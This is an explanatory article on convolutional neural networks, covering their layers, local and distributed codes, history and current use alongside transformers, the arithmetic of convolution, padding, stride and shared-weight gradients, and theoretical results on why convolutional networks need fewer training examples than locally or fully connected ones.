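# Convolutional neural networks: shared filters, translation invariance and distributed representations

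## What a convolutional network is

A convolutional neural network is a computer program that learns to recognise patterns in data with a grid layout, most often the pixels of an image. Its first layer applies small arrays of learned weights at every position of the image and passes the results to another layer of the same kind. This repeats until the last layer gives an answer such as "cat" or "truck". Engineers use these networks to sort photographs, find objects in live video and outline tumours in medical scans. Researchers also study the networks themselves. Because the inputs are pictures, a person can look at the images that strongly activate one part of the network and guess what that part detects.

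### Images, layers and training

A computer stores a colour image as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for the strength of red, green and blue. CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, such as cats, frogs, ships and trucks. Each image is 32 pixels wide and 32 pixels high, so it consists of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. The task is to turn these numbers into ten scores, one for each category, with the highest score for the correct category.

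A neural network computes its output in layers. To get one number in a layer, the network multiplies numbers from the previous layer by weights, adds up the products and adds a constant, the bias. It then passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function, usually ReLU (rectified linear unit), max(0, x), which keeps positive values and changes negative ones to zero. Without a nonlinear function, many layers could compute no more than one layer can, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is still a weighted sum. With ReLU, a value can stay at zero until there is enough evidence for some pattern, and later layers can build on that.

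The weights start out as random numbers, and training adjusts them. The training program feeds in an image whose label it knows, and a loss function measures how badly the scores fit that label. An algorithm called backpropagation then works out, for every weight in the network, how much the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. Gradient descent uses this information to move each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

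new weight = old weight − step size × (change in loss per unit change in the weight)

The program repeats this over many thousands of labelled images. Some of the network's weights may come to detect edges or ears because doing so helps lower the loss, although nobody specifies that they should.

In an ordinary network, every number in a layer depends on every number in the layer before, so the number of weights grows quickly with the size of the image. One value in the first layer needs 3,072 weights for a CIFAR-10 image and 120,000 for an image of 200 × 200 pixels, according to CS231n's *Convolutional Neural Networks (CNNs / ConvNets)*, the notes of a Stanford course on computer vision. A convolutional network needs far fewer weights because it computes each value from a small neighbourhood of the previous layer and uses the same weights at every position.

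### A small classifier, from pixels to scores

Oakland University's *CNN Architecture Explorer*, a teaching page, describes a typical small network for CIFAR-10, with three rounds of convolution and pooling followed by two ordinary layers.

| Stage | Grid | Numbers at each position |
|---|---|---|
| Input image | 32 × 32 | 3 |
| First convolution, 32 filters | 32 × 32 | 32 |
| Pooling | 16 × 16 | 32 |
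| Second convolution, 64 filters | 16 × 16 | 64 |
| Pooling | 8 × 8 | 64 |
| Third convolution, 128 filters | 8 × 8 | 128 |
| Pooling | 4 × 4 | 128 |
| Fully connected layer | none | 256 in all |
| Output | none | 10 scores |

The first convolution uses 32 filters. A filter (or kernel) is a small array of learned weights. Here each filter covers 3 × 3 pixels in all three colours, so it has 27 weights. The network places the filter over one spot of the image, computes the weighted sum of the 27 numbers underneath, then moves the filter one pixel along and repeats. The results form a new grid of 32 × 32 values, called the filter's feature map. If the weights match a vertical edge between dark and light, the map has high values wherever the image has such an edge and low values elsewhere.

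Thirty-two filters produce 32 feature maps, so each position has 32 numbers instead of the image's three, which are its red, green and blue values. These numbers are called channels. Because the image and the layer's output both consist of channels, the network can apply the same operation to its own output.

It is often useful to think of a channel as a detector for some pattern, wherever it appears in the image. A channel in this sense is a unit. Many authors call it a "neuron" instead, but CS231n counts each entry in the grid as a separate neuron, and by that count the first convolution here has 32,768 neurons rather than 32 units.

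After the convolution, the network rescales the values in each channel to keep them in a steady range (batch normalisation) and applies ReLU. It then applies pooling, which replaces the values in a neighbourhood with one summary value. This network keeps the largest value in each 2 × 2 block, which halves the width and height of the grid but doesn't change the number of channels. The pooled map still shows that there was an edge somewhere in the block, but no longer exactly where. This contributes a little to translation invariance, which means that the output stays the same when the object moves.

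The filters of the second convolution are also 3 × 3, but they span 32 channels and so have 288 weights each. They combine the outputs of earlier detectors rather than colours, so one of them might respond to a vertical edge that meets a horizontal one. Because pooling has shrunk the grid, each value now depends on a larger patch of the picture, 8 × 8 original pixels. After the third round, a 4 × 4 grid with 128 channels remains, which makes 2,048 numbers. The last two layers are fully connected, meaning that each of their values depends on all the values in the layer before. They reduce the 2,048 numbers to 256 and then to the ten class scores.

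### Local and distributed codes

This classifier outputs a separate number for each category. Training does not require the layers between input and output to be arranged this way, and they could represent a concept like "duck" in two quite different ways.

Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, distinguished local codes from distributed codes, and the field still uses this distinction. In a local code, one unit stands for one concept, whereas in a distributed code, a concept is a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit helps represent many concepts. To illustrate the difference with four animals, suppose each unit is either on (1) or off (0).

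| Animal | Local code, four units | Distributed code, two units |
|---|---|---|
| Duck | 1 0 0 0 | 1 1 |
| Hen | 0 1 0 0 | 1 0 |
| Otter | 0 0 1 0 | 0 1 |
| Cat | 0 0 0 1 | 0 0 |

In the distributed code, the first unit is on for birds and the second is on for animals that live in or on water. There is no duck unit. Hinton and colleagues describe such a unit as standing for a set of items, and the code picks out one item as the overlap of the sets whose units are active. The duck is the bird that lives on water. (The cat gets the pattern with everything off, so a real system would need a further unit to tell a cat from an empty picture.)

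A distributed code is more compact than a local one. With n on/off units, a local code can represent n concepts, while a distributed code has 2ⁿ patterns available. With 20 units, a local code can represent 20 concepts, and a distributed code has over a million patterns.

Sharing units also affects learning. In an example from Hinton and colleagues, a network learns that chimpanzees like onions by changing the weights on the units that are active for chimpanzees. Many of those units are also active for gorillas, so the network becomes more likely to infer that gorillas like onions too. If it later learns that other apes dislike onions, training corrects the weights on the units common to all apes, and only the units that distinguish chimpanzees continue to encode the liking for onions. In a local code, what the network learns about chimpanzees doesn't carry over to gorillas without some extra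 mechanism.

Distributed codes also have disadvantages. If a hen and an otter appear together, both units in the two-unit code turn on, which is the pattern for a duck. Hinton and colleagues discuss this as the binding problem, in which the code fails to record which properties belong together. Some distinctions also become hard for the next layer to draw. For example, no single weighted sum of the two inputs can make a later unit respond to ducks and cats but not to hens or otters. To respond to cats, the unit must be active when both inputs are off. To stay inactive for hens and otters, it needs a negative weight on each input. But a duck turns on both inputs, which suppresses the unit even more. With the local code, this distinction is trivial.

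Whether a code is local or distributed depends on the concept. The first unit in the toy code is a local code for "bird" but also part of a distributed code for "duck". The units of a distributed code need not correspond to natural categories. The four animals would be just as distinguishable if the first unit were on for ducks and cats and the second for ducks and hens. A unit that responds to unrelated things is called polysemantic. In a convolutional network, the units are channels with graded values rather than on/off switches, but they can also form local or distributed codes.

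### A short history

The design goes back to David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's studies of the cat's visual cortex, which found cells that respond to edges in one small region of the visual field and others that keep responding when the edge shifts slightly. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima built the neocognitron on this model, alternating layers of shared filters with layers that shrink the grid, but he did not train it by backpropagation. In 1987 Alex Waibel and colleagues used backpropagation to train the time delay neural network, which shares its weights along time instead of across an image, to distinguish speech sounds such as "b", "d" and "g". By 1989 Yann LeCun's group had trained whole convolutional networks to read handwritten digits, and from 1996 American banks used the group's work to read cheques. Convolutional networks took over computer vision in 2012, when AlexNet, by Alex Krizhevsky,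 Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, won the ImageNet challenge, a contest in labelling photographs. VGG, from Oxford in 2014, replaced AlexNet's mix of filter sizes with 3 × 3 filters throughout and had up to 19 layers. A year later ResNet introduced skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output and made it practical to train networks with more than a hundred layers.

### Present use

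Since 2020 the vision transformer has been a serious alternative to the convolutional network. A transformer cuts the image into patches, and in each layer every patch can draw on information from every other patch, in proportions that depend on the content. A convolutional filter instead covers a fixed neighbourhood with fixed weights. According to *Computer Vision and Its Relationship to Cognitive Science* (2026), transformers have increasingly replaced convolutional networks for most vision tasks, sometimes in hybrids that keep some convolutional filters. But transformers need more data. They have no built-in preference for nearby pixels, and *Evaluation and Analysis of Deep Neural Transformers and Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) links this to their doing worse than convolutional networks on small datasets and better on large ones.

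Image generation is the clearest case of transformers replacing convolutional networks. Diffusion models produce a picture by removing noise from it step by step, and for years they did this with a U-Net, a convolutional network that shrinks the image and then enlarges it again. According to *oboro* (2025), mainstream generators such as Stable Diffusion 1.5 used modified U-Nets until around 2023, and transformers have since become common. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), a survey, attributes the change to scaling, because the quality of transformer-based generators improves predictably as developers use more computation, and U-Nets lacked that predictability. However, *DiCo* (2025) reports state-of-the-art image generation from a purely convolutional design, and argues for returning to convolution because transformers require heavy computation.

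Convolution has held on much better where computing power is scarce. YOLO is a family of networks that find and box objects in images fast enough for live video. In *Ultralytics YOLO26*, Jocher, Qiu and colleagues (2026) present the newest version, which takes between 1.7 and 11.8 milliseconds per image on a modest data-centre graphics card, depending on model size. They attribute the family's continued use partly to its standard convolutional operations, which run on phones and embedded chips as well as on servers, while transformer detectors often need custom operations. They also acknowledge that transformers have narrowed the gap in accuracy. They say YOLO is the most widely deployed real-time detector in industry, a claim to treat with some caution because Ultralytics makes the product. Outside groups choose it for similar reasons, though. *Does YOLO26 Truly Offer Advantages Over Its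 Predecessors for Edge Deployment?* (2026) tests it for spotting dead fish with the limited hardware available on fish farms.

Some developers now use both kinds of network in sequence. *DINOv3* (2025) trained a vision transformer with seven billion weights, then trained much smaller convolutional networks to reproduce its outputs, a process called distillation. The small networks are ConvNeXts, a 2022 update of ResNet that borrows several design choices from transformers. They have between 29 and 198 million weights, according to *Rethinking Feature Conditioning for Robust Forged Media Detection* (2026), and are meant to run on devices. *BenthicDINO* (2026) uses a small ConvNeXt to interpret sonar images of the seabed, because there was little sonar data to train on and the network has to run on an underwater vehicle.

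Convolutional networks also remain strong in medical imaging, at least for segmentation (marking which parts of a scan belong to which organ or tumour). *Deep Learning-Based Segmentation of Peritoneal Cancer Index Regions from CT Imaging* (2026) describes nnU-Net, a U-Net that configures itself for each dataset, as still the state of the art. In *Benchmarking CNN-based Models against Transformer-based Models for Abdominal Multi-Organ Segmentation* (2026), a convolutional network beat three transformer-based ones at outlining abdominal organs, though on a single dataset. It is not clear how long this will last. *Towards Reliable Pediatric Brain Tumor Segmentation* (2025) also reports that convolutional networks dominate the field, but it cites strong recent results from pure transformers. The transformers built for that study did worse, and the team suspects the cause was too little training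 data and too little time spent on the design.

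## The convolutional layer step by step

Every convolution in the small CIFAR-10 classifier does the same calculation. It is easiest to follow in one dimension, where the input is a row of numbers rather than a grid.

### One filter on a row of pixels

For example, a convolutional layer can apply a filter with two weights, [−1, 1], to a row of seven pixels with a bright patch in it, [0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0]. At each position, the layer multiplies the left pixel by −1 and the right pixel by 1, then adds the products. The result is the right pixel minus the left one.

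| Position | Pixels under the filter | Weighted sum | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1, 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

The feature map is therefore [0, 1, 0, −1, 0, 0]. It is positive where the row gets brighter, negative where it gets darker and zero where neighbouring pixels are equal. ReLU changes the −1 to zero, which leaves [0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0], so this channel detects only the rising edge. Detecting the falling edge as well requires a second filter, [1, −1].

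This operation is called convolution, but strictly speaking it is cross-correlation. Mathematical convolution flips the filter before sliding it along (both horizontally and vertically in two dimensions), so [−1, 1] would act as [1, −1] and ReLU would keep the falling edge instead. The difference has no practical effect because the weights are learned. *Convolutions for Images*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, explains that a layer with flipping would learn the same weights in flipped order and produce the same output.

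### Several input and output channels

When the input has several channels, the layer computes one weighted sum per channel, with separate weights for each, and adds these sums together. Dive into Deep Learning's *Multiple Input and Multiple Output Channels* gives an example with two input channels and a 2 × 2 filter. At the top-left position, the first channel has the values 0, 1, 3 and 4, and the filter's weights for that channel are 0, 1, 2 and 3:

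0×0 + 1×1 + 3×2 + 4×3 = 19

The second channel has the values 1, 2, 4 and 5, with weights 1, 2, 3 and 4:

1×1 + 2×2 + 4×3 + 5×4 = 37

The output at this position is 19 + 37 = 56. The textbook's second filter, whose weights are each one larger than the first filter's, gives 76 at the same position, which is the first value of the second output channel.

The general formula is

y[o, i, j] = b[o] + Σ w[o, c, u, v] × x[c, i + u, j + v]

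where the sum runs over c, u and v. The input value x[c, i, j] is the number in channel c at row i and column j, and y[o, i, j] is the value of output channel o at the corresponding place. For a k × k filter, u and v run from 0 to k − 1 and pick out the rows and columns of the filter. The constant b[o] is the bias. PyTorch's *Conv2d*, the documentation of the convolutional layer in a widely used software library, defines the layer in the same way.

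The main properties of the layer are visible in the indices. The weights w have no index i or j, so they are the same at every position (weight sharing). The offsets u and v stay below k, so each output depends only on a small neighbourhood (locality). The index c runs over all the input channels in every filter because channels, unlike pixels, have no meaningful order that would make some of them neighbours.

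### Bias, padding and stride

Each filter has one bias, which the layer adds at every position. With ReLU, the bias works as a threshold. If the edge filter [−1, 1] has a bias of −0.5, a step in brightness from 0 to 1 gives 0.5, which passes through ReLU unchanged. A faint step from 0 to 0.3 gives −0.2, which ReLU sets to zero.

The row of seven pixels gave six outputs because a filter of width 2 fits at only six positions. Each layer with a 3 × 3 filter reduces the grid's width and height by two pixels, so fifteen such layers would shrink a 32 × 32 image to 2 × 2. The textbook chapter *Convolutional Neural Networks* (artint.info) gives this shrinkage as the reason for zero padding, which surrounds the input with a border of zeros. For a filter of odd width k, a border of (k − 1)/2 pixels keeps the grid the same size, so a 3 × 3 filter needs a border of one pixel. PyTorch can also fill the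 border by mirroring the image, repeating its outermost pixels or continuing it from the opposite side.

Near the edge of the image, some of a filter's weights multiply padding. Chaudhry (2024), in *A Simple Sparse Matrix Vector Multiplication Approach to Padded Convolution*, derives a formula for the number of products that don't involve padding. For a 3 × 3 filter with a one-pixel border on an n × n grid, this is (3n − 2)² out of 9n² per channel. In the small classifier, padding accounts for 4% of the products in the first convolution, where the grid is 32 × 32, and 16% in the third, where the grid is 8 × 8.

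The stride is the step between neighbouring positions of the filter. With a stride of 2, the filter moves two pixels at a time, so the output grid is about half as wide and half as high. Dumoulin and Visin (2016), in *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*, point out that this is the same as applying the filter at every position and keeping only every second result. In the edge example, a stride of 2 keeps the first, third and fifth values of [0, 1, 0, −1, 0, 0], which are all zero, so both edges disappear. If the bright patch were one pixel further to the right, the output would be [0, 1, −1] and both edges would remain. This sensitivity to small shifts is one way strides weaken translation invariance.

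Padding and stride together determine the size of the output. Suppose the input has width i, the border has p pixels on each side, the filter has width k and the stride is s. The padded input is i + 2p wide. The filter takes up k of this at its first position, which leaves i + 2p − k pixels for it to move across in steps of s. Adding one for the starting position gives

output width = ⌊(i + 2p − k) / s⌋ + 1

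where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. For the row of seven pixels this is (7 − 2)/1 + 1 = 6. A 3 × 3 filter with a one-pixel border turns a width of 32 into 32 at stride 1, and into ⌊31/2⌋ + 1 = 16 at stride 2.

Because of the rounding, inputs of different sizes can give outputs of the same size. Dumoulin and Visin show that with a 3 × 3 filter, a one-pixel border and a stride of 2, a 5 × 5 input and a 6 × 6 input both give a 3 × 3 output. In the 6 × 6 case, the filter never reaches the last row and column of the padded input.

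### Pooling, 1 × 1 filters and depthwise filters

Pooling slides a window over each channel separately and takes the maximum or the average of the values, so it has no weights to train. The formula for the output size still holds, usually with p = 0. For the row [0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0] that the edge detector produced, a window of size 2 with a stride of 2 gives [1, 0, 0] with max pooling and [0.5, 0, 0] with average pooling. Average pooling is a convolution with fixed, equal weights, but no filter can reproduce max pooling because the maximum is not a weighted sum.

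A 1 × 1 filter covers a single position, so it can combine the channels there but can't detect an edge or any other spatial pattern. On a colour image, for example, a 1 × 1 filter with weights of 0.3 for red, 0.6 for green and 0.1 for blue produces a greyscale version. Dive into Deep Learning describes a 1 × 1 layer as a fully connected layer that the network applies separately at every pixel with the same weights. Designers often use 1 × 1 filters to change the number of channels with relatively few weights. Going from 128 channels to 32 takes 128 × 32 = 4,096 weights, compared with 36,864 for 3 × 3 filters.

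A depthwise filter does the opposite: it covers a neighbourhood but only one input channel. Since depthwise filters never mix channels, designers usually put a layer of 1 × 1 filters after them. The third convolution of the small classifier, which goes from 64 channels to 128, shows how much this can save (leaving out the biases):

- ordinary 3 × 3 filters: 3 × 3 × 64 × 128 = 73,728 weights
- depthwise 3 × 3 filters, then 1 × 1 filters: 3 × 3 × 64 + 64 × 128 = 8,768 weights

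The depthwise version achieves this saving by being less flexible. In an ordinary layer, each of the 128 filters has its own 3 × 3 pattern for every input channel. The depthwise version has only one 3 × 3 pattern per input channel, which all 128 output channels share, so they differ only in how strongly they weight the results.

### How many parameters a layer needs

A layer's parameters are its weights and biases, the numbers that training adjusts. We can see how much locality and weight sharing each reduce the number of parameters by comparing three layers that all turn a 32 × 32 image with 3 channels into a 32 × 32 grid with 16 channels. The input has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values and the output has 32 × 32 × 16 = 16,384.

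| Layer | What has its own parameters | Calculation | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, 3 × 3 | each of 16 filters | (3 × 3 × 3 + 1) × 16 | 448 |
| Locally connected, 3 × 3 | each of 16,384 output values | (3 × 3 × 3 + 1) × 16,384 | 458,752 |
| Fully connected | each of 16,384 output values | (3,072 + 1) × 16,384 | 50,348,032 |

The "+ 1" in each row is the bias. A locally connected layer has small filters like a convolutional one, but with separate weights at each position. Locality alone reduces the number of parameters by a factor of about 110, since each output value depends on 27 inputs instead of 3,072. Weight sharing reduces it by a further factor of 1,024, the number of positions.

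The number of parameters in the convolutional layer also doesn't depend on the size of the image. For an image of 200 × 200 pixels and an output grid of the same size, the convolutional layer still has 448 parameters. The locally connected layer would have about 18 million and the fully connected layer about 77 billion.

Weight sharing doesn't reduce the amount of computation, however. The convolutional layer still computes 16,384 weighted sums of 27 products each, as the locally connected layer does. According to Dive into Deep Learning, a larger layer, with 5 × 5 filters and 128 input and output channels on a 256 × 256 image, needs over 53 billion additions and multiplications. That layer has only 5 × 5 × 128 × 128 = 409,600 weights, but it uses each of them at 65,536 positions.

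### The layer as a matrix

A fully connected layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, with one row for each output value and one column for each input value. A convolutional layer is a special case of this. For the filter [−1, 1] and a row of seven pixels, x₁ to x₇, the matrix has six rows:

| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ | x₅ | x₆ | x₇ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
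| y₂ | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| y₃ | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| y₄ | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| y₅ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| y₆ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 |

The zeros reflect locality, since y₁ depends only on x₁ and x₂, and the repeated −1 and 1 along the diagonals reflect weight sharing. If these two values could differ from row to row, the layer would be locally connected, and if the zeros could change as well, it would be fully connected. A fully connected layer could therefore compute anything a convolutional layer can, but it would have to learn the zeros and the repetition during training. Course notes from the University of Pisa give an example from images, where a fully connected layer uses different weights to detect a vertical edge in the top-left corner than to detect the same edge elsewhere.

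For a two-dimensional image, the layer's input is the grid written row by row as one list. Dumoulin and Visin give the matrix for a 3 × 3 filter on a 4 × 4 grid without padding. It has 4 rows and 16 columns. Each of the filter's nine weights appears four times, filling 36 of the 64 entries, and the rest are zero. Real layers have a far higher share of zeros. The matrix for the 448-parameter layer has 16,384 × 3,072 entries, about 50 million. By Chaudhry's formula, at most 424,128 of them (0.8%) are nonzero, and these contain only 432 different weights.

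Software rarely builds this matrix. According to Chaudhry, most implementations instead rearrange the input with a method called im2col. It copies the pixels under the filter at each position into a column of a new matrix, which for this layer has 27 rows and 1,024 columns. Multiplying the 16 × 27 matrix of filter weights by this new matrix gives all 16 output channels at all 1,024 positions. Im2col copies most pixels several times, but it turns the convolution into an ordinary matrix multiplication, which graphics cards do very quickly. Chaudhry proposes instead to build the original large matrix once and store only its non-zero entries, which avoids multiplying by the padding.

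During training, backpropagation uses the same matrix to pass information about the loss from the layer's output back to its input. As Dumoulin and Visin explain, it multiplies by the matrix's transpose, which has the rows and columns swapped. Some networks also use the transpose as a separate layer to turn a small grid into a larger one.

### The gradient of a shared weight

Training adjusts each weight using its gradient, the change in the loss per unit change in the weight. In a fully connected layer, each weight affects only one output value. A shared weight affects the output at every position, so its gradient must include its effect at each one.

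The one-dimensional layer shows how. Call the filter's weights w₀ and w₁, so that

yᵢ = b + w₀xᵢ + w₁xᵢ₊₁

Suppose each position has its own copy of w₁, as in a locally connected layer. The copy at position i affects only yᵢ, and raising it by one unit raises yᵢ by xᵢ₊₁. Let δᵢ be the change in the loss per unit change in yᵢ, which backpropagation has already computed from the later layers. By the chain rule, the gradient for this copy is δᵢ × xᵢ₊₁.

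Now make all the copies equal again. When the shared weight changes, every copy changes by the same amount, and their effects on the loss add up. If L is the loss, the gradient of the shared weight is therefore the sum of the gradients of its copies:

∂L/∂w₁ = δ₁x₂ + δ₂x₃ + δ₃x₄ + δ₄x₅ + δ₅x₆ + δ₆x₇

The same argument works for a layer with several channels in two dimensions:

∂L/∂w[o, c, u, v] = Σ δ[o, i, j] × x[c, i + u, j + v]

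where the sum runs over all positions i, j. For the bias, the gradient is just the sum of δ[o, i, j] over all positions. In a program this means, as artint.info notes, that backpropagation adds to the gradient of the same weight many times for a single training example.

As a small example, suppose that the layer has no bias or ReLU, that both weights start at zero and that the desired output is [0, 1, 0, −1, 0, 0]. The loss is half the sum of the squared errors, so each δᵢ is the actual output minus the desired one. Since the actual output is zero everywhere, δ is [0, −1, 0, 1, 0, 0]. Only positions 2 and 4 contribute:

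∂L/∂w₀ = δ₂x₂ + δ₄x₄ = (−1 × 0) + (1 × 1) = 1

∂L/∂w₁ = δ₂x₃ + δ₄x₅ = (−1 × 1) + (1 × 0) = −1

With a step size of 1, gradient descent subtracts these gradients from the weights and reaches the correct filter, [−1, 1], in one step. The correction to w₀ comes entirely from the falling edge, and the correction to w₁ from the rising edge. In a locally connected layer, the same step would give position 2 the filter [0, 1] and position 4 the filter [−1, 0], and leave the filters at the other positions unchanged. Neither of these two filters detects edges; [0, 1], for example, responds to any bright pixel on the right. Sharing one filter across positions therefore lets a layer learn from fewer training images.

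Dive into Deep Learning runs a similar test on a 6 × 8 image with a dark band down the middle. The target output comes from the filter [1, −1], and the program starts from random weights. Each update sums over 42 positions. In this run, the squared error falls to 0.27 after ten updates, and the weights are 1.04 and −0.93.

In a real classifier, the values of δ come from the class scores rather than from a desired feature map, and usually all ten scores contribute to each value. A change that raises the score for "cat" lowers the loss on pictures of cats and increases it on pictures of trucks. Each training step also combines the gradients from a batch of images. In the first layer of the small classifier, a batch of 128 images gives 128 × 1,024 = 131,072 terms for a single weight, and their sum determines whether the weight goes up or down.

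Training therefore fits each weight to every place and every class at once. The weight stops changing when the terms cancel out, even if many of them are far from zero. Suppose a filter would work best with one set of weights near the top of photographs, where there is often sky, and another set near the bottom. It will end up with a compromise, unless the layer has enough filters to use a separate one for each. Similarly, a filter for dark circles could lower the loss on trucks, because of their wheels, and on cats, because of their eyes, so both classes would influence its weights.

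ReLU limits this to some extent. Where it outputs zero, a slight change in the weights doesn't change the output, so δ is zero and the position adds nothing to the sum. (Batch normalisation complicates this a little, because it rescales each value using the average of the whole channel.) A unit's weights therefore depend mainly on the places that activate it. A unit that is active only on dogs' ears can get better at detecting them without interference from trucks, but if truck wheels activate it too, training will fit it to both.

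## What small filters and shared weights do for learning

Locality and weight sharing both reduce the number of weights in a layer. In the edge-detector example, sharing also let the layer learn the right filter from a single row of pixels. Researchers test how much each property helps learning in general by comparing convolutional networks, which have both, with locally connected networks, which have only locality, and fully connected networks, which have neither. They usually measure sample complexity, the number of training examples a network needs before its error on new examples falls below a chosen level.

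### Why counting weights is not enough

One explanation for the success of convolutional networks is that they have fewer weights. A network with many weights can fit its training images in many ways, some of which will fail on new images. Classical learning theory gives bounds on the gap between training error and test error, and these bounds grow with the number of weights.

These bounds limit how badly a large network can do, but they don't show that it will do badly. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2020), in *Computational Separation Between Convolutional and Fully-Connected Networks*, trained both kinds of network on CIFAR-10, with two, four or six layers and a range of widths. The convolutional networks were more accurate at any given number of weights, and having many weights did not hurt accuracy.

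Li, Zhang and Arora (2020), in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?*, conclude that any proof that convolutional networks need fewer examples also has to take the training algorithm into account. A convolutional layer is a special case of a fully connected one, so a training program could force a fully connected network to keep the zeros and repeated weights of a convolution at every step. The network would then learn exactly as a convolutional one does, from the same number of examples. The advantage therefore depends on whether ordinary gradient descent, starting from random weights, arrives at small repeated filters without being forced to. There is some evidence that it rarely does. According to Neyshabur (2020), in *Towards Learning Convolutions from Scratch*, d'Ascoli and colleagues found in 2019 that gradient descent has difficulty reaching the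 weights that make a fully connected network equivalent to a convolutional one.

### Fully connected networks and shuffled pixels

If we shuffle the pixels of every training and test image in the same way, the pictures look like noise to a person, but a fully connected network learns just as well as before. Each unit in its first layer has one weight per pixel, so moving the weights along with the pixels leaves the output unchanged. The gradient of each weight moves with its pixel too, so the two versions still match after every training step. Because the weights start as independent random numbers, the shuffled starting weights are just as likely as the original ones. A fully connected network therefore starts with no information about which pixels are neighbours and has to learn this from the training images.

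With plain gradient descent and normally distributed starting weights, the same argument covers rotations. If we write an image as a list x of n numbers, we can treat it as a point in n-dimensional space and rotate that space with a matrix U. Each number in the rotated image Ux is a mixture of all the original ones. If W contains the weights of the first layer, then

(WUᵀ)(Ux) = Wx

because UᵀU leaves every point where it was. A network with weights WUᵀ thus treats the rotated images exactly as the original network treats the original images. Li and colleagues call this property orthogonal equivariance. It means that a fully connected network can't learn a task more easily than it learns any rotated version of that task, including versions in which nothing local remains.

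A simple example from Li and colleagues shows how sharing weights can reduce the number of training examples needed. Each input is a row of n pixels, all zero except one that is either 1 or −1, and the label is the sign of that pixel. In a single fully connected unit, the gradient of a weight is proportional to its pixel, so the weight changes only if some training example has its non-zero pixel at that position. After fewer than n/2 examples, more than half of the positions have never been non-zero. At those positions the answer depends only on the random starting weights and is wrong half of the time. The overall error is therefore at least a quarter, and equivariance extends this result to fully connected networks of any depth. A convolutional network that adds up the outputs of a one-pixel filter could learn the task from a single example, because it uses the same weight at every position.

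The main theorem of Li and colleagues gives a larger gap. The inputs are n random numbers from a normal distribution, and the label depends on whether the squares of the first half add up to more than the squares of the second half. Any fully connected network trained by an orthogonally equivariant method needs on the order of n² examples, while the number a two-layer convolutional network needs doesn't depend on n. The n² arises because a rotation of n-dimensional space has n(n − 1)/2 adjustable angles, and the labels, which provide at most one bit each, must supply enough information to distinguish the rotated versions of the task.

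This theorem doesn't cover some popular training methods. Adam, for example, adapts the step size of each weight separately, so its results change under rotation, though not under shuffling. Li and colleagues prove a weaker result for such methods, using the task of classifying whether two white pixels in a black row are adjacent or have one pixel between them. A fully connected network needs at least n/10 examples to get three quarters of the answers right, while the number a convolutional network needs again doesn't grow with n.

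### Locality alone

Both results compare convolutional networks with fully connected ones, so they don't separate locality from weight sharing. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz isolate locality with a task where the input is a row of n black or white pixels and the label depends only on a short run of consecutive pixels at a fixed place. Weight sharing doesn't help here, because a filter only has to work in one place. Their proof that a convolutional network can learn the task efficiently also works for a locally connected network.

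For fully connected networks, Malach and Shalev-Shwartz consider a hard case in which the label depends on whether the number of black pixels in the run is even or odd. In a row of 64 pixels, a run of six can be in only 59 places. But the initial weights of a fully connected network don't favour neighbouring pixels, so training finds a run of six no more easily than any other set of six pixels, and there are 74,974,368 sets of six in total. They show that the average squared gradient at the start of training shrinks in proportion to this number. When the run's length grows like the logarithm of n, gradient descent gets stuck at the start unless the network is impractically large.

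This result concerns computation rather than sample complexity. The training images may contain enough information, but the gradient is too small for training to use it. Even-or-odd labels are also known to be very hard for gradient descent, so the result doesn't imply that fully connected networks have the same trouble with ordinary visual patterns.

### A signal that can appear anywhere

Lahoti, Karp and colleagues (2024), in *Role of Locality and Weight Sharing in Image-Based Tasks*, designed a task that separates the effects of small filters and shared weights and looks more like vision. Each input has k patches of d numbers. One patch, chosen at random, contains a fixed pattern of d numbers, the signal, multiplied by either 1 or −1. The label is this multiplier, regardless of which patch contains the signal. Random noise is added to every patch. The network isn't given the signal or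 its position and has to learn from labelled examples.

The three networks in the comparison are as alike as possible. Each has one layer of filters, sets small filter outputs to zero and adds up the rest. The convolutional network has one filter with d weights, which it applies to every patch of the input. The locally connected network has a separate filter for each patch, and the fully connected network has k filters that each cover the whole input.

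The table gives the results for k = 64 and d = 27, values that would fit a colour image of 24 × 24 pixels cut into 64 patches of 3 × 3 pixels.

| Network | Weights | Examples needed | For k = 64, d = 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | d | about k + d are enough | 91 |
| Locally connected | kd | at least about kd | 1,728 |
| Fully connected | k²d | at least about k²d | 110,592 |

These numbers show how the requirements grow, but they leave out constant factors, logarithms and the strength of the noise, so they are not predictions of how many images a real network would need. If the image doubles in width and height, k becomes 256. The convolutional figure then roughly triples to 283, while the fully connected figure rises sixteenfold to almost 1.8 million.

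The first factor of k comes from not sharing weights. With m training examples, each patch contains the signal in only about m/k of them. In a locally connected network, each patch has its own filter, which can learn the signal only from those examples. Finding a pattern of d numbers in noise takes on the order of d examples, so m/k must be at least about d, and m at least about kd. In a convolutional network, the patches share one filter, so all m examples train it.

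The second factor of k comes from the lack of locality. A fully connected network also has to learn the signal separately for each patch, from m/k examples, but its architecture doesn't specify which inputs belong to the patch. Because of orthogonal equivariance, the pattern it has to learn could point in almost any direction in the space of all kd inputs, so learning it takes on the order of kd examples instead of d. Therefore m/k must be at least about kd, which means m must be at least about k²d.

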